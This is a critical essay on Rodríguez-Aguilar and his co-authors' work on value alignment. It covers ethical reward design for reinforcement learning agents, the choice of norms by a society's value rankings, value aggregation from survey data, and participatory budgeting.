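# Juan Antonio Rodríguez-Aguilar on value alignment in multi-agent systems

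## Value alignment as a problem of designing the environment

Value alignment is the problem of making artificial agents act according to human values. An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to reach a goal. In a multi-agent system, several agents act in a shared environment, and often different people built them for different purposes. Juan Antonio Rodríguez-Aguilar, a computer scientist working near Barcelona, treats value alignment in such systems as an engineering problem. He and his co-authors ask which rules and rewards a designer should build into an environment so that agents pursuing their own goals do best by behaving ethically.

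Rodríguez-Aguilar is a research professor at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA) of CSIC, the Spanish National Research Council. In his curriculum vitae, Rodriguez Aguilar (2024) lists a year at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a doctorate from the Autonomous University of Barcelona in 2001, and the founding in 1999 of iSOCO, CSIC's first spin-off company, which sold purchasing software to companies. Many of the student projects he supervised early on were about electronic auctions. Later ones were about regulated societies of agents, including a doctoral thesis on governing open multi-agent systems through norms and another on generating such norms while the system runs. Two other doctoral students, Marc Serramia (2021) and Manel Rodríguez Soto (2023), brought moral values into this work. Maite López-Sánchez of the University of Barcelona co-supervised both, and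 she and these two students are his main co-authors on the subject.

For general audiences, he focuses on AI for social good. CSIC's *Seis expertos debaten las implicaciones éticas de la inteligencia artificial* (2019) announced a debate on AI ethics in Madrid, where his topic was how AI can help groups of people cooperate in education and mobility. *Artificial intelligence fostering shared and sustainable mobility* (2023), which he co-wrote for the city magazine Barcelona Metròpolis, argues for large-scale ridesharing and describes a simulator for city governments. Officials can enter the environmental gains they want and the delays they will accept, and the simulator works out the ridesharing policy that would produce them. The article concludes that such uses "give deeper meaning to our technical efforts". He has also represented a Spanish ministry in an OECD expert group on AI in the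 labour market since 2024, according to his Barcelona School of Economics profile, *Juan Antonio Rodríguez Aguilar*. His positions on value alignment come from co-written papers, and he shares credit for them with his co-authors.

### The basic concepts

*Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment* (Rodríguez Soto, 2023), the thesis that Rodríguez-Aguilar co-supervised, uses an example in which two agents move along a narrow path, each towards its own destination. A piece of garbage lies in front of one of them. That agent can throw the garbage aside at once and perhaps hit the other agent, wait until the other has gone and then push the garbage aside, or carry it to the nearest bin and arrive late.

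The state of the scene at any moment is the positions of the two agents and the garbage. The agent picks an action, the state changes (partly by chance, since the other agent may move or stand still), and the agent receives a numerical reward. In one version of the scene, the reward is 20 on arrival and −1 at every moment before it. The states, the actions, the probabilities of passing from one state to another and the rewards form a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of one agent's learning problem. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each state. In reinforcement learning, the agent finds its policy by trial and error, and an optimal policy collects the most expected reward. With rewards of 20 and −1, the optimal policy is to throw the garbage and hurry on.

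Those rewards don't account for the other agent. A norm is a rule that prohibits, permits or obliges an action in a given situation, and here a norm could prohibit throwing garbage at others. A designer can bring this norm into the learning problem by adding a separate reward function that scores actions for civility, alongside the one that scores speed. An MDP with a separate reward function for each objective is called a multi-objective MDP (MOMDP). If both agents are learning, each with its own rewards, the model is a Markov game.

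### Which part of the problem the authors take on

Rodríguez-Aguilar and his colleagues adopt a distinction from Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) separates the technical question of how to encode values in artificial agents, so that they reliably do what they ought to do, from the normative question of which values it would be right to encode. Gabriel concentrates on the normative question, while Rodríguez-Aguilar and his colleagues address the technical one. They want to prove that ethical behaviour will result, whereas most work using reinforcement learning trains an agent and then looks at what it has learned.

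In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar divide the field differently, by what needs to be designed. Most research on AI ethics focuses on responsible AI systems, meaning ones that are fair, reliable, accountable or transparent. Other researchers study how agents can learn to choose value-aligned actions while interacting with their environment. A system designer can also enact norms that steer agents towards such actions. Rodríguez-Aguilar has worked on both learning agents and norms, and in both cases the central figure has the powers of a legislator. For norm selection, Serramia and colleagues treat the designer as a policy maker who already knows the candidate norms, the values each one promotes or demotes, and the society's preferences among those values. They do not ask where these preferences come from, but they start from them because they think a society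 should be regulated according to its own moral values.

### A moral value in two parts

A designer who wants to reward civility must first write down what it requires. Rodríguez-Aguilar and his co-authors prefer this to the popular alternative of letting the agent infer the requirements from watching people. They object that people's conduct reveals their habits, which may or may not be ethical, and that an agent trained this way has no explicit norm to reason with. For example, they want it stated as a rule that a robot sent to buy something must never steal it.

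They therefore define a moral value as a pair ⟨N, E⟩. N is a finite set of norms, each of which prohibits, permits or obliges an action. E is an evaluation function that scores actions from −1 (strongly demotes the value) to 1 (strongly promotes it). To be consistent with N, E must score prohibited actions below zero and obligatory actions at zero or higher. For civility, N contains one norm, which prohibits hitting the other agent with the garbage. E assigns −1 to hitting the agent and 1 to using the bin. Pushing the garbage aside when nobody is near breaks no norm, and Rodríguez Soto treats it as neutral.

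An agent could obey the norm perfectly without putting the garbage in the bin, by waiting, pushing it aside and leaving it for someone else. Another norm could oblige every passer-by to clean up, but that would burden people who dropped nothing. Traditional ethical theories sorted actions into the obligatory, the prohibited and the permitted. Around 1960 the philosophers J. O. Urmson and Roderick Chisholm drew attention to actions that fit none of these categories well because they are good but not obligatory. Philosophers call such actions supererogatory, and charity is a common example. In this definition of value, the norms set the minimum, and the evaluation function accounts for good actions that go beyond it.

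Their definition of ethical behaviour fits poorly with this motivation. They count behaviour as ethical only if it complies with every norm and is also as praiseworthy as possible. They introduced using the bin as a good deed beyond duty, yet an agent that could use the bin and doesn't fails to count as ethical. They concede that the definition seems too restrictive, but defend it as a requirement for their mathematical guarantees, comparable to the assumption in game theory that a rational agent always maximises its utility. That seems a fair modelling choice, but it is less convincing as an account of ethics, since an agent that waits and gently pushes the garbage aside has done nothing wrong by their own norms.

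### Changing the environment and not the agent

Rodríguez Soto raises three objections to what he calls the agent-centric approach, which is to build an agent that can handle all the reward functions of a MOMDP, such as one for speed and another for civility. Learning with several objectives needs more complex algorithms. The approach also assumes that the agent is willing to take the ethical rewards into account and that the designer controls how the agent learns. A designer has no such control over agents that third parties have built.

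His alternative is to merge the two reward functions into one before the agent starts to learn. For example, say arriving early is worth 10 and arriving late 5, while using the bin earns one ethical point and hitting the other agent loses one. The merged reward adds the ethical points, multiplied by a weight w, to the points for arrival. Using the bin then yields 5 + w and throwing yields 10 − w, so the bin is the better choice for any w above 2.5. With such a weight, an agent that maximizes reward will learn to use the bin, even with the most basic learning algorithm.

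The idea draws on two older fields, mechanism design and research on social dilemmas. Mechanism design is the branch of economics behind much auction theory, and was familiar to Rodríguez-Aguilar from his background in auctions. Researchers in this field take the participants' preferences as fixed and look for incentives that lead them to a socially desirable outcome. Social dilemmas are situations in which everyone pursues their own interest and everyone ends up worse off. A "structural solution" to such a dilemma changes the rules of the situation, typically by adding sanctions or rewards. Mechanism design is concerned only with the participants' own utilities, whereas Rodríguez-Aguilar and his co-authors add an ethical objective from outside that none of the agents need share.

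The authors are right that learning becomes simpler for the agent, but the difficulty shifts to the designer, who has to analyse the two-objective problem beforehand to find the right weight. The claim about agents built by others needs more scrutiny, because the authors say they cannot alter agents' preferences, yet their method rewrites the rewards that the agents maximise.

The approach is consistent if the merged reward is understood as working like a fine or subsidy. A fine for littering changes what littering costs people, but not their wish for money and time. Similarly, the agent always prefers more reward, and the designer changes which actions bring it. But a merged reward works only on an agent that takes its reward from the environment, just as a fine works only on people who mind losing money. Every agent in a simulation is built to take its reward this way, and the same is more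 or less true on an online platform that pays agents or charges them fees. If a delivery robot's manufacturer computes its rewards inside the machine, however, the weights announced by the street's owner won't affect what the robot learns unless the manufacturer agrees to count them.

Merging the rewards still helps. In a MOMDP, the agent receives the two rewards separately and can ignore the one for civility. An ordinary learner that receives only a single combined number can't separate them. An agent that already has its own goal and tracks its arrival times could still disregard the ethical part.

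A fine must also be large enough, and to set it the legislator needs some idea of what people gain by breaking the rule. Similarly, if arriving early were worth 100 to the agent instead of 10, the weight would have to exceed 47.5, and a weight of 3 would not deter the agent from throwing garbage. The method takes the agent's individual reward function as an input, so the designer must know the agent's goals, even without controlling its learning algorithm. That knowledge may be hard to get when agents come from many builders. As the authors point out, even a well-chosen weight leaves the agent free to misbehave. It makes misbehaviour a losing strategy, but an agent that learns by trial and error will try some losing strategies first.

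### How neutral the technical half is

The technique works largely regardless of which values the designer chooses. The calculation accepts whatever norms and scores the designer supplies, and it would enforce a cruel society's norms as reliably as a kind one's. Rodríguez Soto regards values as facts about good and bad, and so as more than preferences, but the mathematics does not depend on this view.

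The model allows less choice in the form a morality takes. This supports Gabriel's argument that the normative and technical sides of alignment are interrelated. An agent must satisfy the ethical objective in full and may pursue its own goal only within the options that remain, so no gain in speed can make up for any loss of civility. That sounds right when the goal is to get to work on time. But suppose the agent is carrying medicine to a patient, and the designer has entered the delivery as its individual goal and civility as the only moral value. The agent will then make the detour to the bin while the patient waits. Someone who weighs consequences would call that a moral mistake, one the designer made when sorting the objectives, before any calculation began.

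The designer could correct it by making care for the patient a moral value too, but then the two values may conflict. The authors assume that the norms within a moral value never contradict one another, and they leave out genuine moral dilemmas. They follow the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that a true dilemma has good arguments for every option, so a machine that decides wrongly does no more harm than a human would. This argument is plausible for a single decision but weaker for a policy, which settles the same dilemma the same way every time and for every agent that has learned it, whereas people would choose differently from one another.

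Russell's argument covers only situations in which no option is better than the rest. Choosing between the medicine and the garbage is not such a dilemma, since almost everyone would put the patient first. Here the designer needs a way to specify which value matters more, and *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends the design of environments to several moral values at once.

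## Choosing a society's norms by the values they support, 2018–2024

Rodríguez-Aguilar and his colleagues first ranked values to choose rules for a whole society, and later ranked them for learning agents. In *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018) ask which norms an authority should enact when many are acceptable on their own and the society prefers some moral values to others. One use they had in mind was Parlement et Citoyens, a website where French citizens help draft laws. By November 2017 its 11 consultations had produced 1,411 proposed articles. Some such proposals conflict, as those for open data and for privacy can, and others repeat one another.

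### From a list of norms to the best set

The first step is to record how the norms relate to one another. In *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020) use the example of an airport border. A norm that lets everyone cross freely is incompatible with any norm that requires a check. Showing an identity card and showing a passport are substitutes, so one is enough. A norm that requires everyone to fill in a customs form makes separate norms for locals and foreigners redundant. Serramia et al. call a set of norms sound if it contains no such conflicts or repetitions.

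Next, the policy maker links norms to values. In the 2018 method, the policy maker rates each norm for each value from −1 (it fully demotes the value) to 1 (it fully promotes it). The method also uses the ranking of values to give each value a utility, equal to a small positive amount plus the utilities of the values immediately below it. A norm's score is the sum of its ratings, each multiplied by the utility of the corresponding value. The score of a set of norms is the sum of its norms' scores.

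An optimiser then looks for the sound set with the highest score. Each norm has a variable x that equals 1 if the authority enacts it and 0 if not. If two norms i and j cannot both be enacted, the constraint is xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1. The policy maker can also set a budget and give weight to low cost and to covering as many of the candidate norms as possible.

The problem is NP-hard, so solving time can grow exponentially in the worst case, but Serramia and colleagues found it manageable in practice. They generated thousands of artificial problems and solved them with commercial software on an ordinary desktop processor. The hardest kinds took about 1.6 seconds on average with 500 norms, 7 seconds with 1,000 and 280 seconds with 5,000. Including values made little difference to solving time. With 5,000 norms, the median was 199 seconds without values and between 191 and 227 seconds with them. The human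 work is the larger obstacle, because someone would have to supply 14,110 ratings to cover the 1,411 French articles and ten values.

### A worked example

In *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (2023), Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues derive these ratings from judgements about actions. For each value, an action has two scores between −1 and 1, one for doing it and one for not doing it. An obligation's rating for that value is half the difference between the two scores. A prohibition's rating is the same number with the opposite sign. A permission's rating is a fraction of the obligation's, and the policy maker chooses the fraction.

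They return to the example of agents who find garbage in their way, and rank civility above timeliness. Cleaning it up scores 0.8 for civility and leaving it scores 0, so obliging agents to clean it up promotes civility by (0.8 − 0)/2 = 0.4. Under their formula, timeliness is worth 1 and civility is worth 2. They set the fraction for permissions at 1.

| Candidate norm | Civility (worth 2) | Timeliness (worth 1) | Total |
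|---|---|---|---|
| Oblige agents to clean up garbage in their way | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Oblige agents to clean up all garbage they see | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Permit agents to kick garbage aside | −1 | 1 | −1 |

No two of these norms can be adopted together, so the optimiser chooses only the first. If timeliness ranked above civility, the totals would be −0.6, −1.5 and 1, and the optimiser would choose the norm that permits kicking.

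The result also depends on how the ranking is turned into numbers, and the authors say there is no universal way to do this. If civility, which ranks first, were worth 1.2 times as much as timeliness, every total would be negative and the best set would be empty. Under the same ranking, if civility were worth more than five times as much, the duty to clean up all visible garbage would win.

The result also depends on which norms are listed as candidates. By the same scores, a prohibition on kicking garbage would earn 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, more than any norm in the table, but the method can't select it because it isn't on the list.

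### Doing without the numbers

In 2020 Rodríguez-Aguilar and his co-authors had already criticised their own use of numerical scores, because policy makers find it hard to judge how much a norm promotes a value, and because adding up the scores favours larger sets of norms. Suppose that free movement ranks above safety at the airport, with free movement worth 2 and safety worth 1. A passport check, a security check and a customs form, which each promote safety, then score 3 together, more than the 2 scored by free crossing.

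That calculation leaves out demotion, which the 2018 method can count. If each check fully demotes free movement and free crossing fully demotes safety, each check scores 1 − 2 = −1 and free crossing scores 2 − 1 = 1, so the method chooses free crossing. The criticism still holds in a more general form. Serramia and colleagues describe "mediocre norms", which slightly promote less important values and don't affect the most important ones. Enough of them can displace an incompatible norm that promotes the value people care about most.

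The 2020 method uses only the order of the values, and the policy maker states which values each norm promotes but not how strongly. The method ranks one norm above another if it promotes more of the top-ranked values, and uses lower values only to break ties. It then ranks sets of norms in the same way, by how many of the top-ranked norms they contain, then how many of the next. Seven norms make 128 possible sets, so instead of listing them all, Serramia and colleagues give the optimiser weights that reproduce the ranking. At the airport, free crossing gets a weight of 7 and the other six norms get 1 each, so those six together cannot outweigh it. They prove that the optimiser always returns a top-ranked sound set.

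This solves the problem of mediocre norms, but an airport that valued free movement only slightly more than safety would end up with no checks at all. When values rank equally, the number of norms matters again. All seven norms then weigh the same, and the three checks together outweigh free crossing, so whoever drafts the list could help one side by splitting a rule in two. The 2020 method also ignores whether norms demote values. In 2023 the group returned to adding up numbers, and listed the approach's "inherently utilitarian" character as its first limitation.

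### Three countries, two laws

Serramia and colleagues tried the 2023 method on real data from the 2017 European Values Study, a large survey of public attitudes. They chose two values, religion and permissiveness, and asked whether Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic should permit or prohibit adoption by same-sex couples and justified divorce. They weighted religion by the share of respondents who called it important (31% in Sweden, 72% in Albania and 22% in the Czech Republic) and permissiveness by the remaining share. They took the judgements from religious and non-religious people's answers on whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples and whether divorce can be justified.

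Permitting adoption scored 0.56 in Sweden, 0.07 in the Czech Republic and −0.62 in Albania. Permitting divorce scored 0.70, 0.25 and −0.29, respectively. The method therefore recommended permitting adoption and divorce in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibiting them in Albania.

The paper presents this as a proof of concept, and it shows that the same word can stand for different judgements. Religious Swedes approved of both practices more than non-religious Albanians did. But the values do not affect the result, because multiplying each group's average answer by its share of the population and adding the results gives the average answer of the whole population. An opinion poll would have led to the same laws. The method also applies its inputs so literally that its recommendation for Albania would ban divorce even in cases that the norm itself describes as justified.

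### Judging actions or judging outcomes

Carles Sierra and Nieves Montes, at the same institute, judge norms by their results. In *Value alignment*, Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021) represent a value as a preference over states of the world. A norm is aligned with the value to the extent that it leads to states that rank higher. In *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra use this consequentialist view to design norms automatically. Their norms have adjustable parameters, such as a tax rate, and a program searches for the settings whose simulated outcomes best serve a value. They also calculate each norm's Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages what the norm adds to every possible combination of the others.

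Serramia and his co-authors need a list of norms, the relations between them, a ranking of values and a judgement of each action. They don't need to predict what people will do, so their method can be used where nobody can model the society, but it can't detect a norm that backfires. If people dropped more litter once others had a duty to pick it up, the duty to clean would still score 0.3. That score also stays the same whatever other norms are in force, so the method misses how norms help or hinder one another, apart from conflicts and redundancies.

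Sierra and Montes could detect both effects, but only if their model of the society includes them. They need to know how agents respond to each norm and how to score the resulting states, and mistakes in the model lead to mistakes in the norms they choose. Some values are also hard to express as preferences over outcomes. Honesty, for example, concerns how people act even when a lie would leave everyone equally well off.

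### Whose ranking?

All of these methods start from a given view of what is valuable. In 2018 Serramia and colleagues suggested that a ranking of values could reflect preferences that citizens share, or come from the programme of an elected government. In *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (2022), Lera-Leri, Bistaffa, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues tried to compute such a ranking from the views of people who disagree.

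They treat the task as a regression, finding the numbers that lie closest to everyone's views. Suppose each member i of a group has a weight wᵢ and gives a number xᵢ, such as how strongly they prefer one value to another. The consensus s is the number that minimises the sum of wᵢ|xᵢ − s|ᵖ. As the exponent p grows, the largest disagreements count for more. With equal weights, the consensus at p = 1 is the median, which stays close to the bulk of the group, and at p = 2 it is the average. At p = ∞, it is the midpoint between the two most extreme views. The researchers call the p = 1 consensus utilitarian and the p = ∞ consensus egalitarian. They compute one consensus for how actions are judged under each value and another for the preferences between values.

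They applied this to 34 countries, again using survey answers on religion, adoption and divorce. In the table below, a preference above 0.5 ranks religiosity above permissiveness, and a positive judgement means approval. At p = ∞, the result is the same whether or not large countries are given more weight.

| | p = 1, countries equal | p = 1, weighted by population | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for religiosity | 0.504 | 0.444 | 0.580 |
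| Adoption, judged by religiosity | −0.288 | 0.007 | −0.158 |
| Adoption, judged by permissiveness | −0.054 | 0.187 | −0.077 |
| Divorce, judged by religiosity | 0.013 | 0.123 | 0.029 |
| Divorce, judged by permissiveness | 0.318 | 0.503 | 0.234 |

When countries are weighted by population, the majority-like consensus puts permissiveness first and approves of adoption by same-sex couples, though only barely on the religious side. The fairness-like consensus reverses both results. Its preference of 0.580 is halfway between the Czech Republic at 0.22 and Georgia at 0.94, so Georgia, with fewer than five million people, has as much influence on it as all the larger countries on the other side.

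Lera-Leri and colleagues connect this solution to John Rawls's concern for the worst-off member of society. The comparison is weak because in their calculation the worst-off country is the one whose opinion lies furthest from the consensus, while Rawls was concerned with how people's lives go. Same-sex couples have the most at stake in the adoption law, yet the supposedly fairer consensus goes against them because opinion in some countries is strongly hostile. A country at the extreme can also move the midpoint towards itself by overstating its view.

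*Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to individual citizens. In 2020 the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked residents to divide 100 points among six energy policies and explain their choices in writing. On average they gave 29.05 points to the municipality taking the lead, 21.72 to residents organising things themselves and 4.71 to becoming a major energy supplier.

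The points show which policies residents wanted, but not why. To estimate how each person ranked five values, the researchers linked every policy to the values it served and added up the points. In one example, a resident gives 30, 40, 10 and 20 points to the first four policies. Cost-effectiveness is relevant to all four and scores 100, while self-determination is relevant only to the first two and scores 70. The researchers used the written explanations to correct the links and break ties. The corrections matter a great deal because the initial table links cost-effectiveness to all six policies, which gives that value the full 100 points for every resident, whatever they chose.

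Other researchers have questioned whether one value of p, or even one consensus, is enough. *A General Approach for Computing a Consensus* (2024) describes a way to balance several values of p at once, because earlier attempts to combine them leaned heavily towards p = 1. In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) look for several agreements among people who each state how much they are willing to concede. On data from the same two kinds of source, the Dutch consultation method and the European survey, they report substantially higher individual utilities than existing aggregation methods. Higher utilities are to be expected when people don't have to share a single compromise, although a country still needs a single adoption law.

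### Values and votes in city budgets

In participatory budgeting, residents propose projects and vote on which ones the city should fund. Choosing the projects resembles choosing norms, but with a fixed budget. *Value Alignment in Participatory Budgeting* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for choosing projects by both citizen support and alignment with values, and tests it on two real cases. The researchers conclude that a city can consider both criteria without necessarily compromising the will of its citizens.

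A made-up case shows how the second criterion can change the result. A city has €100,000 to spend and ranks sustainability first among its values. A sports court costs the whole sum and has 900 votes. A tree-planting scheme and a bicycle park cost €50,000 each and have 400 votes each. By votes alone the court wins, 900 to 800. If value alignment is weighted heavily enough, the two smaller projects win on sustainability despite having 100 fewer votes. Whether that respects the citizens' will depends on who supplied the ranking, because officials would be overruling a vote, while residents would have expressed two conflicting wishes.

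### Good norms and good behaviour

Even a perfect set of norms is only part of value alignment, since agents must also act on those norms. In *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023) object that earlier work in machine ethics treats values as labels on actions or states, when they should be part of how an agent reasons. The objection also applies to norm selection, where the policy maker uses values to choose the norms. The agents never need to know those values, so they have nothing to guide them in situations no norm covers.

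Serramia and colleagues answer part of this by keeping norm selection separate from how agents learn. They also argue, following Sierra, that because norms regulate behaviour, aligning them with a society's values will align behaviour too. This holds only for agents that obey the norms. An agent that gains by kicking garbage aside will keep doing so even under the best norms, unless it loses something by breaking them.

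## Making ethical behaviour the best choice for a single learner, 2020–2022

The penalty needed to deter an agent from breaking a norm depends on how much the agent gains by breaking it. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020), in *A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas*, studied this in a grid version of the garbage scene, which they named the Public Civility Game. Two agents cross the grid to their own destinations, and a piece of garbage lies in one cell. Both agents learn by trial and error. An agent still receives 20 for arriving and −1 for delay, and it loses 3 if the garbage hits it.

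Counting only these rewards, two uncivil agents expect 5.45 each and two civil agents expect 5.30 each. An uncivil agent paired with a civil one expects 6.38, while the civil one expects 4.37. Being uncivil earns an agent more whatever the other does, so mutual incivility is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing its policy alone. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use the term sequential moral dilemma for a game like this, in which ethical behaviour is possible but at least one equilibrium is unethical. Unlike players in the prisoner's dilemma, who would both be better off if both cooperated, two civil agents do slightly worse than two uncivil ones, so even shared self-interest gives them no reason to keep the street clean, and the designer has to supply one.

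The researchers added a penalty of 10 for throwing garbage at the other agent and a reward of 10 for putting it in a bin. They trained the agents 300 times under each set of rewards, with these average results:

| Rewards | Steps to destination | Episodes in which an agent is hurt | Episodes in which the garbage ends up in a bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual only | 3.68 | 63% | 13% |
| Individual and penalty | 4.05 | 0% | 45% |
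| Individual, penalty and bin reward | 4.08 | 0% | 100% |

The penalty alone ended the violence and added about a third of a step per trip. Adding the bin reward then got the street cleaned up, with almost no extra time.

However, the researchers chose both numbers by hand. They had proved that a choice works if every agent does better in the worst case of behaving ethically than in the best case of behaving unethically. They could use this condition to check a choice, although checking takes a lot of computation in larger games. It didn't give them a procedure for finding one.

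### From a moral value to a single reward

A year later the same three authors presented a procedure for a simpler case, in which one agent learns and the other follows a fixed rule. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021) divides the design into two steps. Reward specification turns a moral value into rewards, and ethical embedding combines these with the agent's individual reward. The paper covers only the embedding. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues added the specification in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2022).

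Reward specification starts from the definition of a moral value as a set of norms and an evaluation function. The agent receives −1 whenever it does something prohibited or fails to do something obligatory that it could have done. These penalties add up to the normative reward, RN. The evaluative reward, RE, equals an action's score if the score is positive and zero otherwise. The agent receives no penalty for blameworthy but permitted actions because the authors did not want to restrict it beyond the norms. This also saves the designer work, since only praiseworthy actions need scores.

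The merged reward is R0 + w(RN + RE), where R0 is the individual reward and w is the ethical weight. Norms and praise share one weight because the authors consider them equally important.

### Why a large enough weight always works

Policies are compared by their expected total rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Each policy has an individual total V0, a normative total VN and an evaluative total VE. A policy is ethical if no other policy has a higher VN or a higher VE. The 2022 paper is stricter about norms and requires a VN of zero, which means no violations. An ethical-optimal policy has the highest V0 of all the ethical policies. In the game, an agent following such a policy takes the garbage to the bin and otherwise gets to its destination as fast as it can.

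The central theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and actions, and that at least one ethical policy exists. The authors link the second assumption to the ethical principle that "ought implies can". Under these assumptions, some weight makes every optimal policy ethical-optimal.

The proof shows that a large enough weight w on ethical reward rules out every unethical policy. Any unethical policy collects less ethical reward than an ethical one, say by d, but may collect more individual reward, say by g. The ethical policy has the higher weighted total when w × d is greater than g, or equivalently when w is greater than g/d. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies (ones that always choose the same action in the same state), so one of these ratios is the largest. If w is above that ratio, no unethical policy can be optimal. Some policy must be optimal,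 so the optimal policy must be ethical. All ethical policies have the same ethical total, so an optimal one has the most individual reward among them.

### The Public Civility Game in numbers

The 2021 version of the game keeps the same rewards for arrival and delay, the same penalty and the same bin reward of 10. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues find three policies that can be optimal. The Unethical policy throws the garbage out of the way at once, the Regimented policy avoids hitting anyone, and the Ethical policy uses the bin.

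| Policy | Individual (V0) | Normative (VN) | Evaluative (VE) | Optimal when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Regimented | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| Ethical | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The totals are small because each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.7. A bin reward of 10 delayed by four steps is worth 10 × 0.7⁴, or about 2.4. The individual totals match delays of three, four and five steps before arrival. A three-step delay, for example, gives 20 × 0.7³ − (1 + 0.7 + 0.49) = 4.67. Sparing the other agent therefore adds one step, and using the bin adds another.

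With the ethical rewards included, the Unethical policy is worth 4.67 − 10w, the Regimented policy 2.27, and the Ethical policy 0.59 + 2.4w. Unethical and Regimented tie at w = (4.67 − 2.27)/10 = 0.24, and Regimented and Ethical tie at w = (2.27 − 0.59)/2.4 = 0.7. A designer who guessed a weight of 0.5 would get an agent that hurts nobody but ignores the bin.

### Finding the weight

Larger environments have far too many policies to compare one by one. The method therefore computes the convex hull, which is the set of policies that are best for at least one weight. It adapts an existing algorithm, Convex Hull Value Iteration, to search only weights of the required form. If the hull contains n policies, the original algorithm takes on the order of n log n times as long as solving the same problem with a single reward.

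The designer then takes the two policies on the hull with the highest ethical totals and finds the weight at which they tie. *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, a workshop paper from the same year, proves that the designer can ignore all the others. As the weight rises, policies with higher and higher ethical totals become the best choice, so the last one the most ethical policy has to beat is the one with the second-highest total. In the game, that is the Regimented policy. It ties with the Ethical policy at a weight of exactly 0.7, so the paper uses a slightly higher weight, 0.71.

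The designer has already computed the ethical policy and could program it directly into an agent they control. Teaching the policy through rewards is therefore useful mainly for agents that someone else controls.

They tested the weight of 0.71 with Q-learning, a basic algorithm that estimates how good each action is in each state. Over 5,000 iterations the agent learned to take the garbage to the bin. Its totals settled at 0.59 for the individual objective and 2.4 for the ethical one in fewer than 1,500 episodes.

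In 2022, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues describe what appears to be the same run, but their figures are inconsistent. They change the ethical rewards from 10 and −10 to 1 and −1, so the weight has to exceed 7, and they choose 7.1. However, they still report a weight of 0.71 and an ethical total of 2.4 for the Q-learning run, both from the older scale. On the new scale the total would be 0.24, and an agent trained with a weight of 0.71 would learn the Unethical policy, which remains optimal up to a weight of about 5.2.

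### A margin of one per cent

With a weight of 0.71 on the older scale, the Ethical policy is worth 0.59 + 0.71 × 2.4 = 2.294, about 1% more than the Regimented policy's 2.27. In the workshop paper's version of the game, the Regimented policy has an individual total of 1.43 and an ethical total of 1.2, apparently because it uses the bin about half the time. This narrows the margin to 2.294 against 2.282.

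Q-learning will find an optimal policy in a small environment like this one if it trains long enough, so the thin margin did not matter in the test. But a learner that stops early, or that can only approximate the value of each action, could settle on the Regimented policy, which earns almost as much reward. The theorem covers only optimal policies, so it does not guarantee that a policy collecting 99% of the possible reward will ever use the bin.

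A larger weight would make such mistakes less likely. With a weight of 2, the Ethical policy would be worth 5.39, while the Regimented policy would stay at 2.27. The theorem permits a larger weight, but the authors prefer the smallest one because it changes the agent's original environment the least, and they later found further reasons for it in deep learning. For an imperfect learner, adding only 0.01 to the threshold seems to protect the agent's original goal at too great a risk to its ethical behaviour.

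### What the guarantee takes for granted

Rodríguez-Aguilar and his co-authors define an ethical policy by the ethical rewards it collects, so any mistake in those rewards becomes part of the definition. Suppose an agent could take garbage back out of the bin, and the designer had rewarded every deposit. The policy with the highest evaluative total would be to take the same piece out and put it back repeatedly, and the theorem would guarantee a weight that makes this policy optimal.

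Because future rewards are discounted, the definition rules out even a short delay. An agent that pauses for one step before using the bin collects 1.68 instead of 2.4, so its behaviour does not count as ethical. Rodríguez Soto considers the objection that a policy with 95% of the possible ethical reward should count. He replies that if some good actions are optional, the designer should leave them out of the moral value. This preserves the definition, but the agent then has no incentive to perform those actions.

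Norms and praiseworthy actions must also be compatible. The authors specify RN and RE separately so that an agent cannot collect praise while disregarding norms. Yet the merged reward adds the two with equal weight, so a good deed can cancel out a violation. The assumption that an ethical policy exists prevents this, because such a policy must be the best on both RN and RE.

Suppose instead that two pieces of garbage lie behind a bystander, and the agent can reach them only by knocking the bystander over. The violation costs 1 and each piece put in the bin earns 1. Ignoring delays, leaving the garbage alone earns 0, and knocking the bystander over to bin both pieces earns −1 + 2 = 1. No policy is best for both norms and praise, so the theorem does not apply. The algorithm would still produce a weight, because it looks only for the highest sum, and that weight would encourage violence. The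 2021 formulation allows a separate, larger weight on norms, which would help in this case. The authors set the two weights equal because their theorem doesn't need them to differ.

Much depends on the designer's choices, as a second application shows. *An Ethical Conversational Agent to Respectfully Conduct In-Game Surveys* (Roselló-Marín, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2022), which Rodríguez Soto includes in his thesis, applied the method to a chatbot that questions people while they play the video game Pong. The chatbot's individual objective was to collect valid answers, and its moral value was respect. It lost 2 points for asking a question when the player was busy or when the answer was slow or invalid, and 2 points for staying silent when the player was idle. It gained 1 point for a quick, valid answer from an idle player. The threshold was about 0.492, and the researchers used a weight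 of 0.5.
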